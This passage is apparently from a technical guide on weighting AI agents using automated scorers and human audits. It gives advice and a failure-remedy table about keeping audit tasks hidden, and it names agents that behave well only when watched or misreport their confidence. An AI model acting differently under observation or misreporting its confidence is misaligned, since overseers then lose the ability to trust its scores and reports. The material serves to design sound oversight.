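The audit tasks must be new and the agents must not recognize them as checks, or the corrected scores will overrate agents that behave well only when watched. The simplest way to conceal which tasks are audited is to choose them after the agents have answered. Audit results used to set the weights can't also serve as an independent test of them, so the operator should keep some audited tasks out of the track record.

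### Match the remedy to the failure

| Failure | What helps | What it assumes or costs |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer always overrates one agent | A weight cap at first, then audit-corrected scores | The cap also holds back better agents, and audits take people or reliable tests |
| Judges make different mistakes | An average of several judges | Their errors must be mostly independent |
| All the judges share a mistake | Audits by a different method, or a weight cap | The audit must not share the mistake |
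| The scorer breaks for a while | Corrected records, capped weights, discounting of old scores | Someone must notice the fault to correct the records |
| True value rises, then falls | An early stop or a chi-squared limit | Needs an audit at the starting weights and a positive correlation |
| Correcting one bias promotes another overrated agent | A check of the next winner's audited true value | The agents must be fixed |
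| Agents have short records or different tasks | A minimum share of randomly assigned tasks for each agent | Weaker agents get some of the work |
| Agents misreport their confidence | A truthful update rule | Needs a reliable record of outcomes |
| Agents change as they gain weight | A cap per supplier and fresh audits at the current weights | Harm between audits has no fixed limit |
| An agent causes rare disasters | Trials on disposable copies, human approval of risky steps, a weight cap | The cap reduces the risk but doesn't remove it |
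| Every agent in the pool fails | A better agent or a person | No choice of weights helps |
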